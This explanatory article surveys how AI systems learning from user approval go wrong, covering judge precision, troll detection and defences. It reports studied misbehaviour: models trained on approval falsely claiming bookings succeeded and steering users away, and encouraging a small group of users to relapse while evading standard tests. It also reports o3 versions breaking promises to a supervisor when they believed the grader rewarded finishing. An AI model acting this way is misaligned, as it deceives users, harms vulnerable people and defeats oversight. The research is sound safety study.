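The quality of the lessons depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, t the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The share of lessons that are real successes is then

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the learner makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 20, and the judge accepts 59% of the successes, or about 12. If the judge also accepts 5% of the 80 failures, that adds 4 bad lessons, and precision is about 75%. If the judge accepts only 1% of the failures, that adds fewer than one bad lesson, and precision is about 94%.

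Precision also depends on how good the learner is. If the learner's success rate drops from 20% to 2%, only about 55% of the lessons from the same strict judge are successes. A learner that gets worse therefore receives worse lessons.

Even with a high average, a failure can also become a lesson on the first night. If 24 of the 30 attempts fail, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%, when f is 5%, and 21% when f is 1%. In Kongsilp's runs, three of five collapsed with the looser reader (f = 5.0%) and one of five with the stricter one (f = 1.2%). These results are close to the calculated chances, but with so few runs that may be luck.

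Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that a higher share of failures always went with a lower score. This correlation is partly circular, because a learner that has already collapsed can only produce failures. Without the runs that used the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61.

The first night is better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used some version of the reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that one never learned from anything.

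These results may not carry over to large assistants, because the skill was so simple. The learner mostly learned to finish a purchase, a habit that a handful of examples can teach and can probably also destroy. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks of feedback based on the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before.

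The users were also simulated, and the stricter reader's instructions included an example very similar to the give-up that had fooled the earlier version. Only the runs without the true outcome got second attempts at failed tasks and trained on those attempts, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

### When the user can't see the result

In the shop, the simulated user always knew what the learner had bought. Kongsilp also used a customer-service test in which the learner changes bookings and orders in a database the customer never sees. A model Kongsilp hadn't designed played the customer.

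One customer asked to cancel all their flights. The learner didn't do it, but the customer replied in French that this was perfect. The strict reader correctly took this as approval. Overall, 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

If customers are equally likely to approve of a failure and a success, then t equals f, the formula reduces to p, and the lessons are no better than a random sample of the learner's attempts. On airline tasks, the lessons were worse than a random sample. Before any training, the reader found approval after 30% of failures and only 6% of successes, probably because the right response to some airline requests was to refuse them.

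After 30 days of learning from reactions, the larger learner's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. On airline tasks it fell from 25% to 2%, while runs with the true outcome improved from 28% to 35%.

But even the runs with the true outcome got worse overall, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where the learner succeeded most often, and they did worse at the other kinds of task. Some of those changes are small enough to be chance, since there were only three runs of each kind. Still, a judge that accepts only real successes can skew the lessons toward tasks the learner already does well.

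### Telling helpers from trolls

Ju, Xu, Weston and colleagues at Meta tested ways of finding malicious teachers in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using only about 200 messages. Each simulated user supplied and labelled roughly ten. In most tests, half the users were trolls. When the trolls flipped 80% of their labels, the classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%.

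A program finds suspicious labels by splitting the data into parts, training a model on all but one of them, and using the model to predict the labels in the part left out. A label is suspicious if it differs from the prediction. The program can remove messages with suspicious labels, every message from users with too many suspicious labels, or both.

A softer method scores each message with

trust = α × (probability the model gives this label) + (1 − α) × (average of that probability over the user's other messages).

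Suppose α is 0.5, the user has marked a message as safe, and the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the trust score is 0.75. If they average 0.2, it is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would keep the label from the first user and drop the identical one from the second. (These numbers are invented.)

The table gives the final error rate in percent. The trolls in the last column write only disguised abuse, without swear words, and mark all of it as safe.

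| Method | No trolls | Flip most labels | Label mostly at random | Mark everything safe | Mark disguised abuse safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4 | 31 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Reverse suspicious labels | 6 | 23 | 11 | 18 | 29 |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 31 |
| Blend labels with the model's own predictions | 4 | 24 | 19 | 16 | 21 |
| Remove suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 13 | 20 | 38 |
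| Remove suspicious users, then messages | 5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Trust score | 4 | 15 | 9 | 17 | 30 |
| Perfect removal of mislabelled messages | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Removing both users and messages worked best against most trolls. Removing only users worked less well because it also discards trolls' correct labels, such as the 20% that a troll gets right when flipping 80% of labels.

No method helped against disguised abuse, and most made the results worse. Every example of this abuse in the training data had the same wrong label, so a model trained on the rest of the data learned that label and did not flag the examples being checked. A sincere but mistaken belief that most users share would probably go undetected for the same reason. A user who gave the correct label would disagree with the model's predictions and could be mistaken for a troll.

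Ju and colleagues also tried the trust score on 527 messages from people who had talked to BlenderBot 3. It identified the messages that crowdworkers considered poor better than a score that treated each message separately did. This supports looking at a user's whole record, but the test covered the messages people had written rather than the feedback they had given.

### Teachers who want to be pleased

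Most people who prefer flattery aren't trolls. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions. An "objective" version was told to disagree when it had reason to and to change its mind only for good reasons. Other versions were told to be agreeable, and one had no special instructions.

In an automated test, a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers to factual questions. At the end, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most agreeable version 8.7%.

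In a separate study, 200 people each discussed subjects such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. They gave the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. They didn't rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary version, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users a good deal.

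The factual test was separate from the ratings, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer. People may also have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. But a developer who used these ratings as a reward would train the model away from the version that best resisted pressure.

Users can also approve of something they later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. When Claude drafted messages to partners or relatives, people often accepted them with a word like "perfect". Some later told Claude they regretted sending them. The analysis found signs of such regretted actions in 0.018% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because people who regret a message have little reason to report back. A reward based on "perfect" would have reinforced the draft before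 anyone knew how it turned out.

Williams and colleagues tested the effect of training a model directly on this kind of approval, starting with a safety-trained Llama model with eight billion weights. In each round, simulated users gave its answers a thumbs up or down, and training made the liked answers more likely and the disliked ones less likely. The next round used the updated model.

In one task, the model had to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds, the model was claiming that bookings had succeeded or trying to talk users out of the trip.

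In another task, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs again. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

The other 98% didn't prevent this because the majority's feedback outweighs the minority's only if the model has to treat everyone the same way. Suppose users give 1 for the kind of answer they like and −1 for the other kind. A model that advises everyone sensibly averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each the answers it likes and average 1.

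The harm was also hard to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed little change. When 2% of users were affected, the tests showed no change, because the model behaved badly only with those users. Paid annotators are somewhat harder to exploit this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

Williams and colleagues used other models to play all the users and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. So the experiment shows that training can find such users, but not how many exist. Some certainly exist, since Liu and colleagues found real users thanking models for complying with jailbreaks.

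### Learning to please the grader

In these cases a model could have learned particular habits that happened to earn approval, or it could have learned more generally to work out what its grader wants and do that. A model that follows its grader is hard to tell apart from one that follows its developers' intentions, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

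*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what a model believed about each. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

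They then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

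Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership, though the trend was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others. When the documents set users against leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little during training.

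The grader was a program, so this isn't direct evidence about learning from people. But a learner that tracks what its teacher rewards could exploit any of the six kinds of error, even ones that never came up in training. It would also be hard to catch, because it would look honest to a teacher who rewarded honesty. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

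### What each defence costs

If a developer excludes unclear reactions, the learner gets few lessons. Kongsilp's strict reader let the learner use only 10–13% of its own successes, and its results faded within two months. The lessons also come mainly from people who state their opinions clearly, and they may want different things from other people.

Weighting teachers by their reliability keeps more of the data, but some honest feedback is still lost. When Ju and colleagues used their best method against trolls who flipped most labels, only 54% of the messages it removed were mislabelled. The method also needs several messages from each user, so it is of little use for newcomers, and a troll can come back under a new name.

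Checking outcomes gave Kongsilp's learners their best results in the shop. But most conversations don't end in a purchase or a database entry that a program can check. *RLHS* (2025) instead simulates what would follow from the advice and shows this to the people or models before they give feedback. In three kinds of consulting task, this made the advice more useful than training on immediate reactions did, and users stayed satisfied. The quality of the feedback depends on the simulation, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple one may miss consequences that unfold over many steps.

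A developer can also have another model check the answers that users liked. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice. Mixing in ordinary safety training data barely reduced the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

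Meta limits the influence of user approval by combining it with other rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the "love" reactions that users give to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The developer still has to decide how much each reward should count, and OpenAI got that balance wrong with GPT-4o.

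Delaying updates gives a developer time to find bad lessons, but it doesn't remove them. In one variant of Kongsilp's experiment, the learner trained only after collecting five new lessons, and long attempts no longer counted for more than short ones. Two of five runs still collapsed, compared with three of five without these changes. Users also keep seeing mistakes they have already corrected until the update arrives, and Cursor found that older feedback is harder to learn from.

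A delay is more useful if new evidence arrives in the meantime, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking. Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do as well as what they say, since a shopper who leaves without buying anything hasn't been served, even if they were polite. Nobody has yet tested this over a long run of nightly updates.
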